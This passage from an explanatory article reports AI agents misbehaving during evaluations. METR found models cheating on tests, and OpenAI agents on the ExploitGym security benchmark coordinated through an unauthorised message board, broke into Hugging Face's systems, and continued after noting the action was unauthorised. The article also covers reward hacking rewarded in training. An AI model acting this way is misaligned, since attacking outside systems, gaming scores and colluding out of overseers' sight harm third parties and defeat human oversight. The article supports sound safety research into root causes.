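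A low score might therefore mean that the model lacked the ability or that it used the ability differently. The cheating alone also doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim of scoring well. METR thinks the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often models cheat, which suggests that some of the behaviour depends on the situation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. In each task, a model has to use a known weakness in a program to obtain a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model that could use tools, and meant to keep them apart. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

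OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Agents usually began looking for a way to cheat when their task was impossible. Neither OpenAI nor the test's designers had intended to give them impossible tasks. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

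The agents had already found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read about the test and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got each flag. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions, though it too describes agents reasoning at length about the scoring.

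This is much stronger evidence of goal-directed behaviour than a planned rhyme. When one route to a passing score seemed blocked, the agents looked for others, divided up the work and kept at it for days. Some recognised that they were going beyond their task. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking an unrelated company was arguably unauthorised and could be risky, then continued, "Yet goal solution." Because an evaluation tests a finished model, the score the agents were pursuing would not have changed their weights.

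The agents' goal is less clear. Each agent's prompt gave it a task that included passing the test. But some agents joined experiments that risked their own results to get information for the group, and others adopted goals from messages they read. This doesn't look like a fixed goal of scoring high on their own tests. The model may have a general tendency to pursue whatever objective it encounters, or the agents may have been playing the part of a hacker in a team, in which case the goal would belong to a simulated character.

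The model's behaviour also depended on the instructions and software it ran with, not just on its weights. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the same model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

### Which stage is responsible?

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that such cheating had increased during runs that contributed to the models involved. Probing of the surrounding computer systems had also increased, sometimes because the tools needed for a task weren't working.

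OpenAI says only that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed". It believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. It also points out that users often want a model to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to reward during training. The outside researchers can't settle the matter because their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training.

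The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, to get a better answer, METR wants outside researchers to be able to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also run ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

Even these experiments couldn't show what percentage of the result came from the reward and what percentage from what the model already did, because the two multiply. In the worked example, the trick would have stayed at 1% without the reward, and without that 1% the reward would have had nothing to multiply.

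Researchers can still change one stage of training while keeping the other the same. They could give the base model the same tasks, with many attempts at each, to see whether it ever cheats in the same ways. They could also repeat the reinforcement learning from the same base model, with a scoring program that doesn't reward the cheating. If the cheating still increased, the reward for it couldn't be the whole explanation. The first test is harder to interpret with recent base models, because they learn from a web that already contains text written by earlier assistants. A base model that cheats might have learned to do so from text that reinforcement learning helped to produce.
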